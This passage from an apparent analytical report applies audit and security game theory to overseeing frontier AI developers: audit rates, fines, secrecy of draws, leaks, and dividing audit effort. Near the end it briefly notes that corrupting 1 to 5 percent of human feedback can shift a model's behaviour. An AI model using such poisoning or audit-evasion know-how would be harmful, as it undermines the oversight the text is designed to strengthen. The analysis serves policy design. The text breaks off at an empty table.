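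*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds such a cost. In its main example, a hospital audits whether employees look at patients' records without permission, and chooses which records to inspect and how severely to punish violations. Severe punishment creates a climate of fear that makes staff less productive, even if nobody breaks the rules. At a frontier developer, fear might make engineers reluctant to write down problems or speak freely to an auditor.

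To see how this affects the choice, suppose each million dollars of the threatened fine costs the auditor $12,500 in lost cooperation. The auditor then wants to minimise

10p + 0.0125F, where p = 200/(100 + F).

The first term is the cost of audits. The formula for p is the basic condition with G = 100 and d = 0.5. A fine of 300 gives the lowest total cost, 8.75, with an audit rate of 0.5. A fine of 100 would require constant auditing and raise the total to 11.25. A fine of 900 would cut the cost of audits to 2 but raise the total to 13.25.

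This example has a single best fine, which the auditor could find by raising the fine until the auditor's costs stopped falling. Blocki and colleagues warn that this method can fail when there are several things to audit. The auditor's result may improve, get worse and then improve again as the punishment increases, so an auditor that stops at the first peak can miss the best punishment level. Their algorithm avoids this by doing a separate calculation for each range in which the solution could lie.

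### Which reports to audit

An auditor can save money by using a different audit rate for each kind of report. Economists call the underlying problem costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) introduced a model in which one party has an income that only it can see, and the other can learn it only through a costly check. The two parties agree in advance when a check will take place and how much one will pay the other.

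If each report must either always or never lead to a check, the best contract resembles a loan. The borrower pays a fixed amount, and the lender checks only if the borrower says it cannot pay. The lender need not check a borrower that pays in full, because that borrower would gain nothing by exaggerating its income.

A developer has a similar reason not to report a failure that did not happen, because the report would delay its release. The auditor can therefore concentrate on reports of success.

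Townsend also shows that checking reports at random can be better than checking all of them. Suppose a company's project earns either 100 or 40, and the company owes its lender 60 after a good result and 20 after a bad one. After a good result, an honest company keeps 40. A company that lies keeps 80 if the lender doesn't check and loses everything if it does. If the lender checks half of all reports of bad results, lying is worth 40 on average, the same as honesty. Checking all of them would cost twice as much and achieve no more.

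If the company disliked risk and the punishment had no limit, the audit rate could fall almost to zero, but not all the way, because then nothing would discourage lying. In practice, punishments are limited, so the rate can't be that low.

Border and Sobel find that an authority can also save on audits by giving money back to people it audits and finds honest. The reward works like a larger fine, because a person caught lying misses out on it. For the invented developer, a reward R for a clean audit changes the condition to pd(G + F + R) ≥ G, which allows for violations that the auditor misses. If the developer can pay only 200, a reward of 100 brings the required audit rate back down from two thirds to 0.5. The reward could also be a quicker review of the developer's next release, which might be worth 100 to the developer and cost the auditor very little.

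One disadvantage of auditing reports of success is that most of them may be true. At a rate of 0.51, the auditor spends an average of 5.1 per report. If one test in 40 fails, it spends about 199 on the 39 genuine successes to prevent one concealed failure that would cause 200 in harm. If failures were rarer still, auditing would cost more than the harm it prevented. Similarly, in a simulation by Das and colleagues, the best policy lets everyone claim the highest category if nearly everyone belongs there. But for a failure that would cause 20,000 in harm, auditing would be worth its cost even if only one test in 3,900 failed. The auditor should therefore set priorities by harm as well as by how often tests fail.

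### Planning for the worst equilibrium

When an auditor oversees several developers, each one's best response may depend on what the others do. In *Tax Riots*, Bassetto and Phelan (2008) prove that a tax system designed to make honesty an equilibrium can have a second equilibrium in which households underreport income because they expect others to do so. In an earlier version, Phelan and Bassetto (2004) study how this can happen when the government can audit only a limited number of households.

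Suppose there are ten developers like the invented one, and six of them have failed a test. The auditor can carry out three audits and chooses at random among the developers that report success. If only one of the six conceals its failure, five developers report success, so the one concealing faces a 60 percent chance of an audit and loses 20 on average. If all six conceal their failures, all ten report success, so each of the six faces a 30 percent chance of an audit and gains 40 on average. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which every developer is honest and one in which all six conceal their failures.

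Das and colleagues assume that when several equilibria exist, the people being audited choose the one worst for the auditor. This assumption is cautious but reasonable for frontier developers. They are few and follow each other closely, so they could settle on that equilibrium without explicit agreement.

For an auditor with a fixed budget, their results give a minimum number of audits, equal to the number of developers times the gain from a false claim, divided by the expected loss from being audited. If the auditor can carry out fewer audits than this, everyone claiming success can be an equilibrium whatever the auditor does. In the example, a concealing developer loses 0.5 × 400 = 200 on average when audited, so the minimum is 10 × 100/200 = 5. The auditor needs to be able to carry out more than five audits, although it will rarely use them all. If it commits to auditing 51 percent of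 reports of success, it will carry out about two audits when everyone is honest and about five when everyone claims success. It should therefore commit to a rate rather than a number of audits, and keep money in reserve.

It might seem better to adjust the rates after seeing everyone's reports, for example by auditing more if unusually many developers report success. Das and colleagues prove that this adds nothing under three conditions:

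- The auditor can carry out any number of audits, as long as it pays for each one.
- When the payoff from a claim rises, the penalty for making it falsely rises by no larger a percentage.
- Each agent is too small for its report to affect the overall pattern.

Under these conditions, agents respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, and the auditor could have announced those rates from the start. A fixed fine plus a multiple of the payoff satisfies the second condition. The first fails if the auditor has a fixed budget, and the third fails for frontier AI, where one developer's report can noticeably change the total. Das and colleagues leave open what happens with few agents or with audits that can be wrong. A fixed rate for each kind of report is still a sensible starting point because developers can easily understand it.

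### How far above the threshold

Das and colleagues also show the danger of setting the rate exactly at the threshold. In their example, half of the agents qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An agent who falsely claims 2 pays a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks. At an audit rate of p, a false claim is therefore worth 2 − 4p on average and an honest claim of 1 is worth 1, so the threshold is a rate of one quarter. At exactly this rate, all of the lower group may lie, which leaves the auditor with a payoff of 0.25. Just above it, everyone is honest and the payoff is almost 1.875. No rate is best, because the auditor can always do slightly better by moving closer to the threshold from above without reaching it.

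The auditor therefore has to choose a margin. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) requires honesty to be better than lying by at least a fixed amount, δ. In the invented developer's game, this changes the condition to pd ≥ (G + δ)/(G + F). With δ = 20, the required audit rate is 0.6. According to the paper, this guarantee depends on a credible promise to audit at the stated rate and on fines the regulator can collect.

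Suppose the auditor is unsure of its figures and thinks the developer's gain could be as high as 120 and its own detection rate as low as 0.45. In the worst case, the threshold is 120/(0.45 × 420), or about 0.63, so the auditor might choose an audit rate of 0.65. This would cost only 1.4 more than a rate of 0.51. In that worst case, an auditor that had chosen 0.51 would lose about 159, compared with 6.5 at 0.65. The larger margin is worthwhile if the worst case has even a 1 percent chance of being true.

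### Who decides inside the developer

These calculations treat the developer as one decision-maker that cares only about average gains and losses. If the invented developer feared a fine of 300 as much as others would fear 600, an audit rate of 0.29 would be enough. But a company that will go bankrupt unless it releases its model on time has little reason to care about a fine, since its owners will lose everything anyway. It may conceal a failure even if the auditor is very likely to catch it. An auditor should therefore check a developer's finances before each major release rather than assume that last year's audit rate will still work.

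Delay also weakens a penalty. Suppose the developer gains 100 now, but an investigation and appeals delay its loss of 400 by three years. If the developer values money a year from now at a sixth less than money today, the required audit rate rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

The people who can conceal a failure may also have different incentives from the company. Suppose a manager will receive a $2 million bonus for an on-time release. If someone uncovers the concealment, the manager will lose the bonus and another $1 million in future pay. The manager gains from concealment unless the chance of detection is at least two thirds, although 25 percent would deter the company. Deterring the manager at 25 percent would require an additional loss of $6 million instead of $1 million. The company could increase that loss by making senior staff repay earlier bonuses.

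Staff who gain nothing from a release may make concealment harder. If five people know about a failed test and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is 41 percent. This alone would deter the invented developer, if the reports led to proof and the company knew how likely they were. A manager who can hide a failure without anyone's help faces no such risk. The auditor should therefore find out who could do this and how their pay depends on the release, and check that none of them would profit from concealment.

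## Choosing what to announce and what to keep secret

An auditor has to decide, item by item, what to announce and when, because a fine deters a developer only if the developer knows about it, but announcing a surprise visit would defeat its purpose.

| Information | Who should know it | When it can come out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own conduct | Developer, until an audit uncovers it | After the audit |
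| Developer's gain from concealment | Developer, and the auditor in confidence | Never, if it is commercially sensitive |
| Audit rate and penalty | Everyone | Before the developer acts |
| Acceptance rule | Everyone | Before the auditor sees any evidence |
| Dates of audits | Auditor | When the auditor arrives |
| Records the auditor will check | Nobody, until the developer has sealed them all | At the draw |
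| Test items | Auditor | After their last use |
| Auditor's detection rate | Auditor and regulator | When developers underestimate it |

The developer's conduct is private at first, and the audit is meant to uncover it. The developer's gain from concealment may depend on contracts that rivals would like to see, so the auditor should ask for those figures in confidence.

The audit rate and the penalty affect a developer's behavior only through what it expects, so a developer that does not know about a fine will act as if there were none. If the acceptance rule were secret, an honest developer could not prepare the right evidence, and nobody could tell whether the auditor treated every company alike.

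Dates, records and test items have to stay secret only while the developer could still react to them. For example, the auditor can safely reveal which records it drew once the developer has sealed its records.

### What a leak costs

Suppose the auditor audits the invented developer at a rate of 0.5, and the developer learns the result of each draw before it decides what to report. It then conceals failures only when no audit is coming. It gains 50 on average (figures are still illustrative and in millions of dollars), and the auditor loses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200 = 105, compared with about 5 when the draw is secret and the rate is just high enough to deter concealment. Auditing more often is a poor remedy, because the developer still conceals one failure in ten at a rate of 0.9, and only constant auditing would stop it.

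An imperfect hint can also weaken deterrence. A developer that notices the auditor's staff booking travel may guess the draw correctly 80 percent of the time. At an audit rate of 0.5, when the developer expects no audit, the chance of one is only 0.2, and concealment earns 100 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 60. To deter concealment even then, the auditor would need an audit rate above 0.8.

This kind of leak has happened in accounting. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms' work, and staff at one firm, KPMG, obtained the board's confidential list of inspections planned for 2016. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, they then oversaw a programme to revise the working papers for some of the listed audits after KPMG had issued its reports on them. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. The SEC announced the settlement in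 *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

If KPMG had been required to seal its working papers when it issued each report, its later revisions would have been detectable. An auditor can also check for leaks by adding a few items to its list on the day of the audit. If the planned items have far fewer faults than the late additions, somebody has probably seen the list.

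### A policy the developer can see and believe

Suppose the auditor audits at a rate of 0.51, but the developer thinks the rate is 0.3. The developer conceals every failure, so the auditor carries out its audits without deterring any concealment and loses about 154.

A subtler problem than mistaken beliefs arises when the developer observes the auditor's policy imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage.

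To see why, suppose the auditor chooses between a full programme, with an audit rate of 0.6, and an empty one, with no audits. The auditor cannot change its choice later, but the developer sees only indirect signs of it, such as how many people the auditor has hired, and these signs are occasionally wrong. If the developer is certain that the auditor has chosen the full programme, it will dismiss any sign of an empty one as wrong and comply anyway. The auditor could then choose the empty programme and save 6. So the full programme can't be part of an equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation), however rarely the signs are wrong.

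Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They show that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the ordinary leader-follower outcome.

The same is true of the two programmes. Let n be the probability of a misleading sign and y the probability that the developer conceals a failure after seeing signs of an empty programme. If it sees signs of a full one, it complies. Concealment causes expected harm of 140 under the full programme and 200 under the empty one, so the auditor is indifferent between them when

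6 + 140ny = 200(1 − n)y.

The developer loses 20 on average by concealing under the full programme and gains 100 under the empty one, so it is indifferent about concealing when it puts the chance of a full programme at five in six. These two conditions give the following results.

| Chance of a misleading sign | How often the auditor chooses the full programme | Auditor's expected loss, $ million |
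|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 1% | 99.8% | 6.04 |
| 10% | 97.8% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 93.8% | 7.8 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 20.0 |

A little noise barely hurts the auditor. At 50 percent noise, the signs carry no information, and the auditor loses as much as it would in the simultaneous game.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the dispute on 120 economics students in Berlin. In each pair, the leader chose between an aggressive action, which paid more if the follower gave way, and a moderate one. The follower then received a signal of this choice. The signal was correct 100, 99 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Each group had 20 leaders and played five rounds, with new partners each round.

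Leaders in the noisy groups moved toward the aggressive action, contrary to Bagwell's prediction that they would settle on the moderate one. With 99 percent accuracy, the number choosing the aggressive action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 90 percent accuracy, it rose from 7 to 14. Fewer leaders chose the aggressive action in the first round when accuracy was lower, so noise did discourage inexperienced leaders. A frontier developer and its auditor may have only a few rounds to learn, which is a reason to keep the noise low from the start.

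*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reassuring result to games with many players, but only when the payoffs contain no special coincidences such as exact ties. An audit rate of exactly one half creates such a tie for the invented developer, which is another reason to set the rate above the threshold.

The follower must also be able to observe the leader's action at little or no cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost leads to the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe the action at all. A follower that is sure what it would find has no reason to look, and the leader can take advantage of this. In the paper's model, commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational.

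In a security game, a defender assigns limited resources, such as guards, to targets. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a condition on the possible assignments, the strategy the defender would commit to is also a best response when the attacker cannot observe it, so the defender can use the same strategy either way. This result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a developer can by breaking several rules. The invented auditor is also tempted to skip audits to save money, a temptation that a defender with guards already on duty doesn't have.

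### Half-public policies

In practice, an audit policy is likely to be only partly public. The auditor might publish its audit rate but keep its budget, staffing and list of exceptions secret. The developer then has to guess whether the auditor has the resources to audit at that rate.

The auditor can reduce the guesswork by publishing each quarter how many matters were open to audit and how many audits it completed. The developer can easily compare the number of completed audits with the number of visits it received.

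Vague announcements are also risky, because the auditor can count on a range to deter only as much as its lower end would. If the auditor announces a rate "between 0.4 and 0.6" and audits at 0.6, a developer that assumes 0.45 will conceal every failure, and the auditor will lose 146.

### Publishing the method

Blocki and colleagues argue for public audit methods by analogy with cryptography. A good cipher stays secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. They say audits should likewise work even when people know the mechanism, rather than rely on "security through obscurity". In an audit, the rate and the acceptance rule correspond to the cipher, and the draw corresponds to the key. If the draw leaks, the auditor can make a new one within minutes, whereas replacing the method could take months.

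Publication also lets other people check the developer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) models ordinary users as the auditors. The developer moves first by choosing how well to protect users' data, and each user then decides how much effort to put into checking whether the developer kept its promise. When information is easier to obtain, users judge more confidently and the developer strays less from its promise.

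### Announcing where the auditor will look

The case for keeping secret where the auditor will look is stronger, but it depends on how much auditing the auditor can do. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests with the policing of speed limits. He argues that incentives should be concentrated where people find the desired action hardest. Students who find learning hard should therefore know exactly what the test will cover, even though teachers worry that students will learn only what is on the test.

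Suppose the invented developer has 100 failed tests to report or conceal, and the auditor can run only 30 audits. If the auditor might audit any of the tests, the audit rate is 0.3, the developer conceals every failure, and the auditor loses 173 per failure. If the auditor instead announces that all 30 audits will fall among 59 named tests, without saying which 30, the rate for those tests rises to about 0.51, so the developer reports them honestly and conceals only the other 41. The auditor's average loss falls to 85.

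An auditor that can run 51 audits should not announce which tests it will audit. If it leaves all 100 tests open to audit, it deters all concealment and loses 5.1 per failure. If it announced which 51 it would audit, the developer would conceal the other 49 and the auditor would lose about 103.

An auditor can also convey this information through individual warnings. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) studies databases of sensitive records, in which a system can warn users about suspicious requests and administrators later investigate some of those requests. In the example above, the auditor could draw at random the 30 tests it will audit, warn the developer about those and 29 others, and achieve the same result. The warnings work only if the auditor is held to that ratio. If it sent warnings about all 100 tests, a warning would again mean a 30 percent chance of an audit, and the developer would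 ignore it.

### Keeping test items secret

Test questions need more protection than the list of matters the audit covers, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 300 of 1,000 possible questions, and the auditor will ask 100 of the 1,000, including 30 of those 300. A developer that knows which 100 will be asked can correct the 30 dangerous answers and get a perfect score, while the model still gives dangerous answers to the other 270 questions.

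The auditor can publish the whole pool of 1,000 questions and keep the draw of 100 secret. The developer then has to correct nearly every dangerous answer to be confident of passing, which makes the model safer. This works only if the pool is large and varied enough to represent real use. If it isn't, the auditor should publish only a description of the pool and a few sample questions, so that an honest developer knows what to prepare for.

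The questions also lose value with use, since a test on the developer's machines may leave a copy behind. The auditor should hold back some fresh questions of equal difficulty each time. If a model gives safe answers to 95 of 100 old questions but only 70 of 100 fresh ones, the gap is too large to be explained by chance, and the old questions have probably leaked into its training data.

### Disclosed and undisclosed audits of machine unlearning

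*Governing AI Forgetting* also compares public and secret audit policies for machine unlearning, the removal of particular people's data from a trained model. The company chooses ε, a measure of how much influence remains, and a smaller ε makes its model less accurate. The auditor chooses m, the number of tests. If we ignore false alarms, the probability that the company fails at least one test is

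1 − e^(−mε).

Each test costs c, and the fine for failing is F. The auditor wants a small ε, but it also counts the fines as income.

If the auditor keeps m secret, it can't influence the company's choice of ε, so it takes ε as given and runs ln(Fε/c)/ε tests, the number that maximizes fines minus costs. If it announces m first, it can take the company's response into account. The paper proves that the auditor's total payoff is always higher when it announces m.

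But compliance may be worse. Suppose the fine is 20, a test costs 1, people have asked for 2 percent of the data to be deleted, and the auditor weighs compliance and its own finances equally. The paper's formulas then give these results, in the paper's units.

| | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests, on average | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Remaining influence, ε | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| Chance that the company fails | 40% | 27% |
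| Auditor's payoff | 0.91 | 1.32 |

After a failed audit, the company has to bring ε down to 0.1. Its ε is below 0.1 from the start if the auditor's policy is secret, but above 0.1 if the policy is public. The auditor gains from disclosure because it spends less on tests and collects more fines per test when the company's deletion is laxer. The paper proves that disclosure has this effect only if the auditor gives its finances enough weight relative to compliance. This is a good reason not to let an auditor keep the fines it imposes.

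In simulations, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563 percent and the company's by up to 41 percent. The simulations were based on a tiny model that recognises handwritten digits, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

The paper presents its finding as a challenge to the unannounced and undisclosed inspections that European data protection authorities carry out. But its model concerns only the number of tests. An authority could publish how often it inspects and still arrive without warning.

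### Draws that neither side can steer

If the auditor makes the draw alone and in secret, the developer has to trust that it was random. An auditor might skip an expensive audit, or spare a company it likes, and claim that the choice was random.

The auditor and the developer can jointly choose a sealed record at random. Each picks a number from 0 to 99 and gives the other a fingerprint of that number combined with some random text, so that nobody can find the number by trying all 100. Then both reveal their numbers and add them, dropping any hundreds. For example, 85 and 37 give 22. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

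The side that reveals second sees the result first, so it may claim a technical fault to escape a result it doesn't like. If the developer could get one new draw this way, an audit rate of 0.51 would fall to 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, and the developer would earn 48 on average by concealing. The contract should therefore require an audit if the developer refuses to reveal.

A joint draw is unsuitable for surprise visits because the developer learns the result immediately. For those, the auditor can combine a secret number with a public one:

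1. Before the period begins, the auditor picks a long secret number at random and publishes its fingerprint. It also names a public source of random numbers, such as a particular lottery, and the dates it will use.
2. On each date, after the developer has submitted its reports, the lottery produces a result.
3. For each report, the auditor joins the secret number, the lottery result and the report's title, and computes the fingerprint of the whole. It converts the fingerprint to a fraction between 0 and 1 and audits the report if the fraction is below 0.51.
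4. At the end of the period, the auditor publishes the secret number, and anybody can check every draw.

The auditor can't steer the draw, because it fixed its secret number before the lottery, and the developer can't predict the draw without that number. Nobody can leak the list of audits in advance, because it doesn't exist until the lottery is held. The auditor should use a new secret number in each period, because if it reused a published one, the developer could predict future draws.

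This procedure also makes cheating by the auditor much easier to spot. Once the secret number is public, an outsider can detect even a single skipped audit, whereas the count of audits alone would reveal only a large shortfall. An auditor that refuses to publish the secret number should count as having broken its commitment.

### The auditor's own detection rate

An auditor may know its own ability to find violations better than the developer does. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) analyse a similar trade-off between commitment and secrecy for a defender that commits to a strategy but can disguise some of its resources. They argue that the usual leader-follower model overestimates what attackers can observe and neglects the advantage a defender can gain from choosing what to reveal.

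Suppose the invented developer thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2. If the auditor reveals nothing, the developer uses the average, 0.4, and an audit rate just above 0.625 deters it at a cost of about 6.3. The auditor has to use this audit rate whether the true detection rate is 0.6 or 0.2, because varying it would reveal which one is true.

If the auditor always revealed its detection rate, an audit rate of 0.42 would be enough to deter concealment when the detection rate was 0.6. But when the detection rate was 0.2, the developer would conceal every failure even under constant auditing, and the auditor would lose 170. The auditor's average loss would be about 87, so keeping the detection rate secret is far better here.

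Secrecy is hard to maintain, though. An auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 saves about 2 per failure by proving it. If good auditors always provided such proof, developers would take silence as a sign of weakness. Auditors would therefore have to agree to stay silent before they knew how well their methods worked.

An auditor should reveal its detection rate if developers underestimate it. If the true rate is 0.6 and the developer believes it is 0.2, an audit rate of 0.51 will not deter the developer, and the auditor loses about 144. To convince the developer, the auditor could have an independent group plant violations in a staged audit and publish how many the auditor found.

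A weak auditor may be tempted to bluff. Suppose its detection rate is 0.2, but it claims 0.6 and audits at a rate of 0.42. It loses 4.2 if the developer believes the claim and about 187 if the developer doesn't, compared with 170 if it admits the weakness. In the short run, bluffing therefore has a lower expected loss even if the chance of being believed is only one in ten.

A developer can discover that an auditor has overstated its detection rate, because the developer knows about flaws that the auditor has missed. If an audit finds only one of five flaws the developer already knew about, that result is more than five times as likely with a detection rate of 0.2 as with the claimed rate of 0.6. A developer that had thought the two rates equally likely would now be 84 percent sure that the auditor was bluffing. It might then doubt the published audit rate as well, and it might not believe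 the auditor even after the auditor's methods improved.

A bluff would also mislead the regulator. If the regulator believed that audits already found 60 percent of violations, it might see no need to order better access. A weak auditor can stay silent in public, but it should tell the regulator its true detection rate.

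## Dividing limited audit effort among areas

A frontier developer can break rules in many parts of its business, including safety testing, information security and internal use. The more time an auditor spends on one area, the less it has for the others.

An auditor dividing limited effort among areas faces the same problem as the defender in a security game, who has fewer guards than targets. The defender places the guards at random, and the attacker, who knows the probabilities, picks the target with the highest expected payoff. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), which uses the game as an example, writes the attacker's expected payoff from a target as r − cp. Here r is the reward for attacking the target when it has no guard, p is the probability of a guard, and c measures how effective a guard is. In an audit, r is the developer's gain G and c is d(G + F), which gives the same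 expected gain as in a single area. Blocki and colleagues built their audit games from the security game model.

### Two areas and one team

Suppose the invented developer can gain 100 by concealing a failed safety test or 300 by concealing a security breach. The fine is 300 in either case. All figures are again illustrative and in millions of dollars. The auditor has one team, which can audit one area per period.

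If the team finds every violation in the area it audits (d = 1), audit rates of 0.25 for tests and 0.5 for security are enough to deter the developer. These rates add up to 0.75, so the team has a quarter of its time to spare.

If the detection rate is 0.5, the required audit rates double to 0.5 for tests and 1 for security, which add up to more than one team can manage. The developer will therefore conceal something, and the auditor can only make that less profitable. If the auditor checks tests at rate p and security at rate q, the developer expects 100 − 200p from concealing a failed test and 300 − 300q from concealing a breach. It will choose whichever is larger, so the auditor should move time to the area with the larger expected payoff until the two payoffs are equal.

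| Time on tests / security | Gain from concealing a failed test | Gain from concealing a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 / 1 | 100 | 0 |

The best division is 0.2 and 0.8, which leaves the developer a gain of 60 in either area. An auditor that considered only the rates needed to deter each violation separately would miss this division. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* notes that, in general, the best allocation can leave somebody indifferent between two ways of cheating. It also proves that finding the best allocation is computationally hard when there are many ways to cheat, even if each person can profit from only two of them. With a few broad areas, an auditor can still find the exact answer.

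Reducing the developer's gain is not quite the same as reducing harm. Suppose an undetected test failure causes harm of 200 and an undetected breach causes 600. At rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the developer is indifferent, but the expected harm is 180 if it conceals the test and 360 if it conceals the breach. If the auditor moves another 1 percent of its time to security, the developer prefers to conceal the test, and the expected harm is 181.

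*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the same effect with two guards and four targets. The best plan makes all four targets worth 0 to the attacker, but the defender's average loss ranges from 0.5 at one target to about 4.7 at another. The defender can ensure that the attacker chooses the least harmful target by guarding it slightly less.

In the standard security game, the attacker can hit only one target. If the developer could conceal both violations, it would earn 120 at audit rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected harm would be 540. The auditor would do better to keep its team on security all the time. The developer would then gain nothing by concealing the breach, and if it reported the breach, the harm would be 200. Before dividing its time, the auditor should find out whether the developer could realistically hide both violations.

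### What more capacity achieves

With a detection rate of 0.5, increasing capacity from one team to 1.4 would cut the developer's gain from 60 to 12, but the developer would still conceal something unless capacity exceeded 1.5 teams. The audits' funder might look at the results at 1.4 teams, decide that the extra staff had achieved little, and stop adding capacity just before it would have ended the concealment.

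One team would be enough without more hiring if its detection rate rose to slightly above 0.75, or if the fine rose from 300 to 600. Adding a third area with a gain of 300 would raise the requirement from 0.75 to 1.25 teams even with perfect detection. Before an auditor agrees to cover an area, it should add up the required rates for all areas. If the total exceeds its capacity, it should ask for more staff, better access or larger fines, or take on fewer areas.

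Enough total audit effort may not deter violations if auditors are specialists. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), a sequel to *Audit Games* by the same researchers, models auditors who can each examine only some kinds of violation. Suppose detection is perfect, and a testing specialist is available 40 percent of the time and a security specialist 35 percent. Together they provide the required 0.75, but security needs 0.5, and the testing specialist's spare time can't be used to cover the shortfall. The developer can therefore expect to gain 300 − 0.35 × 600 = 90 by concealing a breach.

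The draw has to stay secret, as it does for audit dates. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if the attacker sees each draw before acting, no random plan does better than the best fixed one. In that case, the audit team could do just as well by staying in one area permanently.

### The record of security games

ARMOR, the first security game in practical use, has planned police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. In 2009, the US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar system to assign marshals to flights, and the US Coast Guard later adopted one for its patrols.

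Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe in *AI for Social Impact* how they set up and evaluated these systems. Attacks on airports are so rare that it is hard to tell whether ARMOR prevented any. The police seized more firearms and drugs after they began using ARMOR, and they used the system for ten years. The Coast Guard reported finding more illicit activity in a port without using more boats. These results are encouraging, but other changes at the same time may explain them.

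Fare inspection on the Los Angeles rail system allowed a better test, because many people travel without a ticket. Late trains and medical emergencies kept inspectors from following the first version's schedules. The researchers redesigned the system to adjust to interruptions and compared it with ordinary patrols over 21 days in 2013. The new version caught significantly more fare evaders. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes this as the only one of the transport and port systems to have had a true field evaluation.

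The test measured how many fare evaders the inspectors caught, not how many they deterred. If deterrence had worked perfectly, they would have caught nobody. A frontier developer is probably a more calculating opponent than a rail passenger, but there are far fewer cases to show whether a policy works.

### A proposal for AI oversight

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games at three stages of an AI model's life. During training, an auditor would decide which human feedback to recheck, because the people who supply it may deliberately corrupt it. According to research cited in the paper, corrupting 1 to 5 percent of such data can noticeably change a model's behaviour. Before release, the auditor would divide its reviewers among subjects such as coding, medicine and law. Once models are in use, a company would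 decide which of its models to trust with which tasks.

The second stage most resembles an audit of a developer. Kim and colleagues point out that a model may make more mistakes in coding than in medicine, while the medical mistakes do more harm. The game would determine how much reviewer time each subject gets, and the reviewers would then test the model as they usually do.

In this proposal, the attacker may be a person who exploits weakly checked subjects or may stand for uncertainty about where failures will occur, and the best allocation depends on which is meant. Suppose the invented developer hides nothing but has overlooked a testing flaw with a probability of 10 percent and a security flaw with a probability of 1 percent. If the testing flaw would cause a harm of 200, the security flaw would cause a harm of 600, and an audit detects either flaw half the time, then auditing testing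 averts 10 of harm on average and auditing security averts 3. Because honest errors don't move to the area the auditor checks least, the team should spend its time on testing to catch them, although deterrence requires it to spend most of its time on security.

Kim and colleagues support their case with the record of security games in other fields, including an estimate that they have saved the US government over $100 million. Coauthor Milind Tambe helped build several of the systems. The team presents no experiments on AI oversight and acknowledges the obstacles. The most serious is that nobody knows the payoffs. At the airport, safety experts could estimate how many lives an attack on each terminal would endanger. The possible failures of an AI model are open-ended, may appear late or only when models interact, and can change quickly. Human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests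 also make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to compare those mistakes.

Spare capacity gives some protection against uncertainty about the developer's payoffs. With perfect detection, the team could raise its audit rates from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6, which would deter the developer even if its gains were just under 200 and 450 instead of 100 and 300. An overstretched auditor has no such protection. With a detection rate of 0.5 and audit rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a developer that had 200 to gain from concealing a failed test would gain 150 on average.

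Sinha and colleagues say that the parameters of a game are never known with certainty, and they describe two further ways to handle this uncertainty. The defender can choose the plan that does best in the worst plausible case, or it can try several plans and learn the attacker's payoffs from how the attacker responds. The second approach is risky with a frontier developer, because a badly chosen plan could lead to a serious violation that the auditor might not detect.

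### When the auditor sees only noisy statistics

If a developer knows that the auditor will concentrate on tests of hacking, it can move its safety engineers to that area and leave other problems unsolved, without hiding anything. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) analyse this shift for an auditor that must protect the privacy of the people in its data.

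The auditor in the model sees statistics, such as how often a system wrongly flags members of each group, instead of individual records. Using a technique called differential privacy, a trusted service adds random noise to each statistic so that the published figures reveal very little about any one person. A privacy budget limits how much the statistics can reveal in total. Giving one statistic a larger share of the budget reduces its noise but protects people less.

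The auditor commits to two allocations, one of its privacy budget and one of its capacity for following up what the statistics show. For each kind of harm, let s be its share of the follow-up capacity and b its privacy budget. In the paper's example, the harm's visibility is

v = s(1 − e^(−b)).

The developer sees these allocations and chooses how much effort, m, to spend on reducing each harm. The effort costs m²/2 and leaves a fraction e^(−m) of the original harm. The developer minimises its visible harm plus the cost of its effort, which gives

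m = v e^(−m).

It therefore works harder on the more visible harms. The auditor cares about all harm and gives each kind a weight w for its importance to society. It tries to minimise the observability gap, which is the sum over all harms of

w(1 − v)e^(−m).

The example has three harms, each starting at size 1, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The total privacy budget is 3. The auditor can divide this budget equally among the harms or favour the first.

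| | Equal division | Favouring the first harm |
|---|---|---|
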